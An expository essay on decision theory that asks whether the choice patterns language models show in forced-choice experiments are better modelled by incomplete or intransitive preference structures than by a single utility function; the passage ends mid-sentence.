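# Are the preferences of language models better modelled as incomplete than as a single utility?

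## Preferences, utility and how language models are asked to choose

A large language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train further to answer questions. Researchers sometimes ask such models for their preferences, such as whether they would rather receive a kayak or a horse, which of two jokes is funnier, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. One answer is little evidence of a model's preferences, so researchers ask about many pairs of options, repeat the questions many times, and look for a compact description of the answers. The most common description gives each option a single number, its utility, and treats answers that contradict the numbers as noise. Rival descriptions use several utility functions, a preference relation that leaves some pairs unranked, or one that contains cycles.

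The answer matters to both theorists of advanced agents and engineers who train language models. Theorists often argue that advanced agents will act as if they maximise the expected value of one utility function, which an agent can do only if it ranks every pair of options. Engineers rely on reward models, which learn from comparisons to give each output a single score. Such scores can misdescribe comparisons that no single ranking produced.

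"Preference" here means a pattern in choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the word in the same way in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. On their account, a model behaves as if certain orderings lay behind its answers, which implies nothing about its experience or inner mechanism.

### Ranking two options

Decision theory starts from one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives strict preference and indifference from this relation. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y, when both hold, so indifference is a definite judgement that the two options rank equally.

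Two conditions on weak preference matter for everything that follows.

- Completeness: for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

An agent violates completeness when, for some pair, neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, calls this a preferential gap and begins with the example of someone who cannot compare having an apple with having an orange. Other writers call it incomparability or incommensurability. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses a more serious example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang holds, though a minority of philosophers disagree, that even if the student could have predicted exactly what each choice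 would bring about, he would neither have preferred one nor thought them equally good.

A preferential gap can also span a range of probabilities. In an example that Gustafsson takes from the economist Robert Aumann, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when the lottery will probably yield coffee, but prefers the lottery when it will probably yield tea. Between these cases, there may be a range of probabilities over which she ranks neither option above the other, rather than an exact probability at which she is indifferent and her preference flips.

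Some gaps in an agent's preferences close with a little thought, and in only one way, because the agent already had a ranking but had not worked it out. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. The Stanford Encyclopedia also allows for gaps that never close, such as one between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) collects doubts about completeness from the theory's own founders, including Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.

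### From a ranking to one utility function

If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, a single utility function U can represent them, meaning that U(X) ≥ U(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y.

To prove this, let U(X) be the number of options Z, including X itself, for which X ≽ Z. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every option in Y's count is also in X's, so U(X) ≥ U(Y). If X ≽ Y fails, completeness gives Y ≽ X, so every option in X's count is also in Y's. Y's count also includes Y, which X's does not, so U(Y) > U(X).

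Conversely, any relation that one utility function represents in this way must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of the real numbers is. These utilities show only the order of the options, so any increasing transformation of them represents the same preferences. For gambles, the size of the differences between utilities also matters, so the preferences must meet further conditions.

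The theorem depends on transitivity of *weak* preference. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, and Chawla and colleagues both state the condition for strict preference only, which is too weak when an agent can be indifferent between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the standard counterexample of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet prefers the first cup to the last. Her strict preferences can still be transitive. But if neighbouring cups have equal utilities, the first and last cups must also have equal utilities, which contradicts her preference for the first. The slip probably makes no difference to the statistical models in either paper, since those models assign scores from the outset.

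### What one answer leaves open

If a language model has to pick between X and Y and picks X, it may prefer X. It may also be indifferent or have a preferential gap, and have picked X because it had to pick one. Or it may prefer Y and have reported this unreliably.

Ignoring indifference can lead a group to a worse choice. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, describes a community choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each may name only one project, Basel and Cora may both name the playground, which then wins by majority, although trees would have pleased Anna and left the others no worse off. An observer can also infer indifference too readily. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) points out that an agent indifferent between all options could have made any choices,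 so universal indifference is consistent with every record of choices.

Unreliable reporting is harder to identify. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky on people who choose differently when shown the same pair of options repeatedly, with no sign that their tastes have changed. They accept that complete preferences reported with random error might explain this observation on its own. Their stronger argument is that people's answers also shift systematically when only the description of the options changes, which random error would not cause. They also distinguish two meanings of "incomplete". The agent may have no ranking of some pair, or it may have one that the observer has not yet found.

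A stated preference is what an agent reports when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers from its choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not followed him. Wang notes that the classical theory of revealed preference assumes that preferences are complete, so under that theory no pattern of choices could count as evidence that they are incomplete.

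That assumption is optional, though. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) cites Eliaz and Ok (2006), who loosen the usual consistency condition on choices so that an incomplete preference can account for those choices. Roughly, picking X then shows that nothing else on the menu was better than X, which is weaker than showing that X was at least as good as everything else.

Mazeika and colleagues describe their own method as mainly one of stated preference. The model names an outcome and does not receive it.

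### Sweetening

To tell a gap from indifference, philosophers improve one option slightly and ask again. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A. If it was indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity it must prefer A+ to B. If it still has no preference between A+ and B, it was not indifferent between A and B. Wang calls this the small improvement test. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a lack of preference that persists after the improvement as "insensitive to mild sweetening".

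The same pattern defeats any attempt to write the agent's preferences as one utility function. Suppose an observer reads "no preference" as "equal utility". Then:

- no preference between A and B gives U(A) = U(B);
- no preference between A+ and B gives U(A+) = U(B);
- so U(A+) = U(A).

But the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires U(A+) > U(A). No assignment of numbers can satisfy both requirements. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay, gives an example in which someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If anchovy had the same utility as each of the others, pepperoni and mushroom would also have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

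Kaivanto counts three strict rankings consistent with the agent's only preference, A+ over A. B can rank above both, below both, or between them. A single utility function without ties can represent only one of these rankings, and the agent's preferences give no basis for choosing which. Representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions is a way to keep the whole set.

A large enough improvement will usually produce a preference even across a gap, as in the cocoa example, so a win for the sweetened option is little evidence against a gap unless the sweetening was small. The test also assumes that indifference is transitive. Someone who wants to keep completeness could say that the agent is indifferent in both comparisons with B and that its indifference is intransitive, as with the cups of coffee. The three comparisons alone do not decide between this explanation and incompleteness.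 They are also informative only if the answers are reliable, which one trial cannot establish.

### The forced-choice protocol

Researchers usually elicit a language model's preferences by forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a ten per cent fall in global poverty. They showed the model two of these as options A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to respond with only "A" or "B".

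A model may favour a letter or a position regardless of content, so they present each pair in both orders. Its answers also vary from one run to the next, because the program draws each word at random from a probability distribution. In most of their experiments they therefore put each prompt to the model ten times, at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that controls how varied the draws are. Pooling the answers gives a frequency for each pair. Invented numbers show how this works for a kayak and a horse:

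| Behaviour of the model | Kayak chosen when listed first | Kayak chosen when listed second | Recorded frequency for the kayak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the kayak in either order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Names whichever option comes first | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Splits its answers in either order | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |

If a model always gives the same letter, whichever order the two options appear in, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent, so they accept the resulting average of one half. A model with a preferential gap between the options could produce the same average.

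Chawla and colleagues use smaller sets of 50 items, so they can ask about all 1,225 pairs. They vary the wording as well as the order, with four versions of each question, half of which give the model a role such as professional comedian. They also replace "A" and "B" with randomly drawn letters. They record the answers in a square table with a row and a column for each item, where each cell counts how often the row's item was chosen over the column's. Dividing each count by the total for that pair gives the choice frequencies, which are the data for any model of the preferences.

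Asking about all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes would take too many queries, so Mazeika and colleagues select pairs as they go. They favour pairs whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far and have similar estimated utilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) follows their set-up with 12,500 comparisons. In each of five rounds, it pairs each of 500 items with five partners. It uses the model's probabilities for the two possible answers directly, whereas Mazeika and colleagues estimate them from repeated samples.

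Papers in this literature measure "completeness" in different ways, and a model's score may not show whether its preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, so a model counts as more complete when its choice probabilities are less often near one half. Yet an agent that is indifferent between every pair of options has complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has a "completeness index" that measures the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model could get the highest score even if its preferences were incomplete throughout.

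However carefully the order and wording are chosen, a format that requires an answer cannot directly show a gap in a model's preferences, because it records one option or the other whatever the model's state. Chawla and colleagues discard any output that names neither item. They also drop the verdict "neither funnier" from the human ratings of their jokes, presumably because their models work with wins and losses. Keeping such answers would only partly solve the problem, since "neither" could express a gap or indifference.

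Some experiments with people don't force them to pick a single option. Gerasimou let subjects choose several items from a menu, and set the rewards so that someone who maximises utility had no reason to include an inferior one. But this design assumes utility maximisation, so items chosen together are counted as equally good. Danan and Ziegelmeyer, whose work Cailloux and Destercke describe, counted two options as incomparable when a person would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. The standard prompt for language models offers no way to postpone, so any evidence of incompleteness has to come from how the choice frequencies for different pairs fit together, or from how they change when one option improves.

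## Representing incomplete preferences with a set of utilities

Suppose someone choosing a flat cares about size and location, and scores them separately. Flat A is large but badly located, with scores of (3, 1). Flat B is small but central, at (1, 3). A+ is flat A with a slightly bigger kitchen and a slightly nearer bus stop, at (3.2, 1.2), and D is mediocre on both, at (1.5, 1.5). She weakly prefers one flat to another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both size and location.

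She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them, because A and A+ are bigger and B is better placed. No single utility function can reproduce this sweetening pattern, but two together reproduce it exactly. She also has no preference between D and any of the other three.

### Aumann's single utility

The earliest theory of this kind, in Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), kept a single utility function but required less of it. It is a counterpart to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. In their theory, an agent whose preferences meet certain axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. E(p, u) denotes the expected utility of lottery p under the utility function u.

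Aumann dropped completeness and kept versions of the other axioms. Apart from transitivity, the main one is independence: p ≽ q exactly when the agent still weakly prefers p after someone mixes both lotteries, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. There is also an Archimedean condition, which roughly excludes differences in value so large that no probability could offset them. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes the kind of function that Aumann sought as follows:

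- if p ≻ q, then E(p, u) > E(q, u);
- if p ∼ q, then E(p, u) = E(q, u).

Neither line holds in reverse. A higher expected utility may reflect a preference, or the agent may have a gap there.

For the flats, size plus location is such a function. It gives A+ 4.4, A and B 4 each, and D 3. Doubling the weight on size also works and puts A above B, while doubling the weight on location puts B above A. Any two positive weights work. A weight of zero on location would fail, because two flats of the same size would tie even though she prefers the better placed one.

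If an item maximises such a function on a menu, no other item on the menu is preferred to it. Evren notes that Aumann saw this as the main merit of his approach, and it may be enough for someone who only needs a defensible choice. But the function cannot be used to recover the preferences, because it ranks or ties every pair of items that the preferences leave unranked, without showing which pairs those were.

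Aumann (1964) reported, in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two do in the example of the flats, or if the preferences satisfy a stronger Archimedean condition.

### Every transitive preference has a set of utilities

Later economists kept all the functions. A set U of utility functions represents a preference relation when

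X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

The agent is then indifferent between two options when every function gives them equal values. She has a preferential gap between X and Y when one function gives X a higher value and another gives Y a higher value. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, found continuous representations of this type for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, studied when such sets exist in general and found the requirements "surprisingly weak" unless the set must be finite.

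If the functions need not be continuous, the preference relation only has to be a preorder, meaning that it is transitive and ranks each option at least as high as itself. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) restates Evren and Ok's result that every preorder has a multi-utility representation.

To prove this, let u_z(X) be 1 if X ≽ z and 0 otherwise, for each option z. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X ≽ z whenever Y ≽ z, so u_z(X) ≥ u_z(Y) for every z. Conversely, suppose u_z(X) ≥ u_z(Y) for every z. Then u_Y(X) ≥ u_Y(Y), and u_Y(Y) is 1 because Y ≽ Y. So u_Y(X) is also 1, which means that X ≽ Y.

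For the four flats, this gives four functions, shown here beside the two scores:

| Flat | Size | Location | At least as good as A | At least as good as A+ | At least as good as B | At least as good as D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last four columns represent her preferences just as well as the two scores do, but they only copy out the relation, one option at a time. The same method works for any transitive preferences, though relations with cycles need a different representation. Finding that some set of utilities fits an agent's preferences therefore shows only that the preferences are transitive. To be worth testing, the claim has to be that a *small* set is enough.

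### How many utilities it takes

Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, connects the size of the set of utilities to order dimension, a mathematical concept that Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced in 1941. Suppose there are countably many options and no exact ties. Then finitely many utilities can represent the agent's preferences if and only if there is a finite set of complete rankings such that she prefers X to Y exactly when every ranking puts X above Y. The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings that meets this condition, which is two in the example of the flats.

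Two rankings are not always enough. Candeal gives an example with six options: L1, L2, L3, H1, H2 and H3. The agent prefers each H to the two Ls with different numbers, and she has no preference between the options in any other pair.

The set can represent the gap between L1 and H1 only if at least one of its rankings puts L1 above H1, and the same goes for the other two pairs. But no ranking can do this for two pairs at once. If it put L1 above H1 and L2 above H2, it would also have to put H1 above L2 and H2 above L1, because the agent has those preferences. The order would then run L1, H1, L2, H2 and back to L1. So each pair needs its own ranking, and Candeal lists three rankings that suffice.

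The argument extends to any number of pairs. Chawla and colleagues put fifty options in each of their sets, and an agent could have transitive preferences over fifty options that take 25 rankings to represent. Candeal also gives an example with infinitely many options that no finite set of rankings can represent. A report that two or three rankings account for fifty items could therefore easily have been false.

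How informative this representation is depends on how many gaps the agent's preferences have. *Beyond Scalars* (Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu, 2025) restates a theorem of Robert Dilworth's that an agent never needs more rankings than there are options in the largest group where she has no preference between any two. If no three options are all unranked against each other, two rankings are always enough.

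Even the smallest set need not be unique. The agent has no preferences among A, B and D, and any ranking of the three together with its reverse represents that. There are three such pairs:

- A, D, B and its reverse B, D, A, which are the rankings by size and by location;
- A, B, D and its reverse D, B, A;
- B, A, D and its reverse D, A, B.

Choices among these three flats cannot show which pair of orderings is right, so they do not alone justify labelling two fitted orderings "size" and "location". In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) avoids choosing a pair arbitrarily by taking every function that respects the preferences. These functions form a cone, and for finitely many options, the rankings they all agree on recover the preference relation exactly. The cone is unique, but it contains no more information than the relation.

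### Expected utility with a set of functions

Lotteries narrow things down. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the theorem that most later work builds on. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries form a preorder and satisfy independence. Suppose they are also continuous, so that if she weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, she also weakly prefers the limit of the first to the limit of the second. Then there is a set U of utility functions on outcomes such that

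p ≽ q exactly when E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U.

With finitely many outcomes, geometry explains why a set of utilities can represent incomplete preferences. Each lottery is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q, which is a direction in which probability moves from some outcomes to others. A direction is favourable if p ≽ q. Mixtures of favourable directions are also favourable, so they form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. Nau (2006) uses the same geometry for a more general problem in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, and notes that when preferences are complete, the cone is an entire half-space, which leaves a single utility function.

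A single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to its unit and zero point, but a set of utilities is unique only in a looser sense. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when each, together with the constant functions, generates the same closed convex cone. For the flats, adding size plus location to the set changes nothing, because a lottery with expected scores at least as high as another's on both also has an expected sum at least as high. Adding size *minus* location would leave more pairs of lotteries unranked. The smallest set that represents these preferences contains only size and location, which are unique up to their units and zero points.

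This settles the ambiguity about A, B and D. An even lottery between A and B has expected scores of (2, 2), so she prefers it to D. One rival pair of rankings is A, B, D and its reverse. The reverse puts D first, so D has a higher utility than any lottery between A and B, and she could not prefer the lottery. The third pair fails for the same reason. If two functions suffice and the agent evaluates gambles by expected utility, one question about a gamble eliminates two of the three pairs.

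The theorem does not guarantee that U is small, though. Evren points out that U may be infinite even when there are finitely many outcomes, so the claim that U is small remains empirical here too.

A function in the set can tie two options even when one is strictly preferred to the other. Size ties two flats of equal size, for example, so someone who maximised it might pick the one in the worse location. If some function f respects all the strict preferences, as Aumann's did, Alcantud and colleagues show that this can be avoided by replacing each function v in the set with the functions v + αf, for every positive rational α. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that under Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's conditions one can always choose a set in which every function respects all the strict preferences. This set is usually larger. Alcantud and colleagues prove that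 on a connected space, such as the space of lotteries, a finite set of continuous functions that each respect all the strict preferences can represent only complete preferences.

Evren interprets the difference psychologically. When every utility in the set respects the strict preferences, each one is like a possible self whose choices the agent might make. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's agent is more like a coalition that ranks one option above another only if no member objects.

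### A lottery that beats D when neither prize does

The agent prefers an even chance of A or B to D, although she prefers neither A nor B to D. Lederman argues in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) that this is a reason to doubt the theory. His example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and likewise for trading two apples for four oranges. An even lottery between the trades has an average gain of one apple and one orange, which she would certainly like. But she will end up with only one of the trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

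Lederman turns this intuition into an axiom, Negative Dominance: if an agent strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g, then she strictly prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this axiom. But he proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the axiom conflicts with independence, and so with every expected-utility representation that uses a set of utility functions. He then constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

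If the consumer took a hundred independent lotteries like this, she would almost certainly end up with more of both fruits, which gives her some reason to accept each one. She has no such assurance with a single lottery, and Lederman's intuition about that case seems hard to dismiss.

A stronger principle, from Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, is that if f₁ is unranked against g₁ and f₂ against g₂, then an even mixture of f₁ and f₂ is unranked against an even mixture of g₁ and g₂. This is too strong because, as Lederman shows, it rules out some obvious preferences. Let B+ be a slightly better version of B, at (1.2, 3.2). An even lottery between A+ and B+ is plainly better than one between A and B. But the agent has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A, so the principle implies that she has none between the two lotteries. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the better lottery,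 since she prefers A+ to A.

No flat on the menu {A, B, D} beats D, so a rule that permits any unbeaten option permits D. But if she chooses by a weighted average of size and location, she never picks D, because it scores only 1.5 and either A or B scores at least 2, whatever the weights. Evren uses a stricter standard of rational choice that excludes options like D. Models of random choice from a set of utilities must also either permit or exclude such options.

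### Undecided tastes and undecided beliefs

So far the agent's indecision has concerned what she values. She could instead be undecided about what is likely. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a model with one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions over states of the world. An act, such as a bet, has a consequence in each state. In its weak form, the rule is that

f ≽ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g under every probability distribution in Π.

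The utility function is unique up to unit and zero point. If Π is closed and convex, it is unique too.

Suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and someone offers her a bet worth 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. She prefers the bet to a sure payment worth 0.2, and she prefers a sure payment worth 0.7 to the bet. She has no preference between the bet and a sure payment worth 0.4, and raising the payment to 0.41 doesn't change that. This is the sweetening pattern again, but here it comes from her imprecise probability, since her utilities are precise.

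Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found evidence in people of the incomplete preferences that Bewley's model describes. They designed decision tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit that model but no model that assumes completeness.

Stating all the probabilities is one way to separate the two sources. An agent who is undecided only in her beliefs can then rank every lottery, but one who is undecided in her tastes will still have gaps in her ranking, even between sure outcomes like the flats. The two are harder to separate in language models, because outcomes presented as certain can still leave a lot unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, ask about a ten per cent fall in global poverty without describing most of its consequences, so a gap could come from either beliefs or tastes.

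Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, provide axioms for agents with a single probability distribution and a set of utilities. They also show that, given independence and continuity, an agent satisfies a condition called partial completeness exactly when its indecision is only about beliefs or only about tastes. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* covers agents who are undecided about both, and includes Bewley's model and the model with a single probability distribution as special cases.

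Beliefs and values are harder to separate when both are undecided. Nau starts with transitivity, independence, continuity and the existence of a best and a worst consequence, with the best strictly better than the worst. He proves that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when a closed convex set of functions v(s, c) represents them. Each v(s, c) is the value of getting consequence c if state s occurs, which combines the probability of the state with the utility of the consequence. Ideally, every function in the set would factor into a probability for the state and a utility for the consequence that is the same in all states.

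If preferences are complete, adding the axiom that preferences between consequences do not depend on the state is enough to ensure that the function representing them factors into a probability and a state-independent utility. Nau shows that without completeness, this axiom guarantees only that *some* functions in the set factor this way.

The difficulty arises because a convex set contains the average of any two of its members. For example, one function might assign rain a probability of 0.2 and a prize a utility of 0.2, while another assigns 0.8 to both. Their average gives rain a probability of 0.5. The probability-weighted utility of the prize averages (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 in rain and (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16 in dry weather. Dividing each by 0.5 gives the prize a utility of 0.68 in rain and 0.32 in dry weather, so its utility depends on the weather in the average, although it does not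 in either original function. Nau proposes a stronger axiom under which pairs of probabilities and state-independent utilities are enough to represent the preferences, though the set of pairs is no longer convex.

He also warns that, even when preferences are complete, an agent who cares more about outcomes when it rains makes the same choices as one who thinks rain more likely, so no record of material choices can fully tell the two agents apart.

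### Completing the preferences

In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences. With finitely many options, we can do this by choosing two unranked options A and B, putting A above B, adding whatever rankings transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. Putting A above B cannot create a cycle, because that would require B to have been at least as good as A already, and the pair would then have been ranked.

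A complete ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, so an agent with transitive preferences over a finite menu can always choose *as if* she had one utility function without ever picking an option when she prefers another on the menu. For lotteries, the completion should also have the expected-utility form, which Aumann sought. With uncountably many options, there may be no utility function. Candeal gives the example of ranking points in the plane by their first coordinate and using the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete, but no real-valued function represents it, so Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu are wrong to state that every completion has a utility function.

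The four flats have twelve completions without ties. Six of them come from a weighted average of size and location:

| Weight on size, out of 1 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | B, D, A+, A |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | B, A+, D, A |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | B, A+, A, D |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | A+, B, A, D |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | A+, A, B, D |
| Above 0.75 | A+, A, D, B |

Each of these rankings is consistent with every preference she has, including her preference for the lottery over D. They differ about which flat is best, and her preferences don't favour any one ranking over the others. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore gives no reason to attribute any of them to her, or to predict that she will take A over B. It also doesn't show that she would be better off adopting one, because that depends on how she handles a series of choices, which the theorem does not address. The whole collection of completions does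 describe her, since Dushnik and Miller proved that the preferences on which all the completions agree are exactly the original ones.

An agent can also complete her preferences without adopting a single expected-utility function. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) gives the agent two preference relations that share one set of probability distributions. The first contains the choices she could convince others are right, and it follows Bewley's rule. The second contains the choices that nobody could convince her are wrong. This second relation is complete and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the set.

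The agent who puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 would then value the bet on rain at 0.3 and a matching bet on dry weather at 0.4. She can rank either bet against any sure payment. But her two values add up to 0.7, whereas under any single probability of rain they would add up to 1, because exactly one of the two bets will pay 1.

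## Representing intransitive preferences

A set of utility functions can represent only transitive preferences, so an agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X needs a different kind of description.

### How orderly rules produce cycles

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in *Nontransitive Preferences*, describes an experiment by Kenneth May, who asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. With 3 for the best on each attribute, their scores are:

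| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X beats Y on intelligence and wealth, Y beats Z on intelligence and looks, and Z beats X on looks and wealth. A student who prefers whichever option wins on more attributes will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each attribute alone gives a transitive ranking. Seventeen students had this cycle, and none had the reverse one. If all 62 students had tossed a coin for each pair, about eight would have shown each cycle, so guessing is a poor explanation. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) suggested that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences "even to an approximation". That seems too strong for this experiment, in which the other 45 students had transitive preferences.

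If the three columns are voters instead of attributes, this is the majority cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The first voter ranks the options X, Y, Z; the second ranks them Y, Z, X; and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three voters then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Counting ignores the size of the differences, but cycles can also arise under rules that take size into account. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. She picks the more intelligent of two applicants if their scores differ by more than one unit, and otherwise the more experienced. Suppose X, Y and Z score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. She picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence.

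Tversky's additive-difference model covers rules like this one, at least as limiting cases. The agent takes the difference between two options on each attribute i, applies an increasing function fᵢ to it, and adds up the results:

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ fᵢ(uᵢ(X) − uᵢ(Y)) ≥ 0, where fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d).

If every fᵢ is linear, the sum splits into a total score for X minus a total score for Y, so the preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only transitive case. With two attributes, transitivity requires only that the functions be the same up to a change of unit, so they may curve.

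A little curvature in the functions applied to the differences is enough to produce a cycle among May's three partners. With linear functions and equal weights, all three tie. If the agent takes square roots of the differences, X's advantage over Y is 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59, and the students' cycle appears. If she cubes them, large differences dominate, so X's advantage is 1 − 8 + 1 = −6 and the cycle runs the other way. She uses all the information she has in both cases.

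Tversky also tried to produce cycles in the laboratory. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the probabilities as sectors of a disc so that small differences were hard to judge. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff and between distant ones by probability. From 18 students he selected the eight who seemed most likely to do this, and had each of them choose between every pair twenty times. The majority choices of six were intransitive, nearly always where he had predicted. Because he selected the students this way, the result is little evidence of how common cycles are, and Tversky did not claim otherwise. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reconsiders his data and argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is still lacking. The dispute is partly about what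 transitivity means when choices vary from trial to trial.

### Scoring pairs instead of options

Fishburn's representation gives a number to each *pair* of options, φ(p, q), which we can think of as the strength of the preference for p over q:

p ≻ q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0, where φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p).

For lotteries p and q, φ(p, q) is the average of φ(a, b) over every outcome a of p and b of q, weighted by the probability of drawing a from p and b from q independently. The function is called skew-symmetric and bilinear (SSB). It is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = E(p, u) − E(q, u).

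Take a cycle with equal strengths, so that φ(X, Y) = φ(Y, Z) = φ(Z, X) = 1, and let m be the lottery that gives each option a probability of one third. Then

φ(m, X) = (φ(X, X) + φ(Y, X) + φ(Z, X))/3 = (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0.

The same holds against Y and Z, and therefore against every lottery over the three. Nothing beats m, so the agent has a best choice even though no utility function represents her preferences. This choice is best only in a weak sense, since m doesn't beat anything either. If lotteries are unavailable, she has no best choice.

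*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) explains why, with finitely many options, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats. The scores φ(a, b) can serve as payoffs in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, as in rock, paper, scissors. The minimax theorem guarantees each player an optimal mixed strategy, which is such a lottery.

In one example, 100 delegates vote on four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The unbeaten mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, with no weight on the fourth budget. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two, so C gets the most. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that linear programming finds it efficiently.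 Some preference models used in training also produce skew-symmetric scores, meaning that the score for A over B is the negative of the score for B over A.

Fishburn's theory gives up independence as well as transitivity. In the equal-strength cycle, the agent prefers X to Y. But when an even chance of Z is mixed into both,

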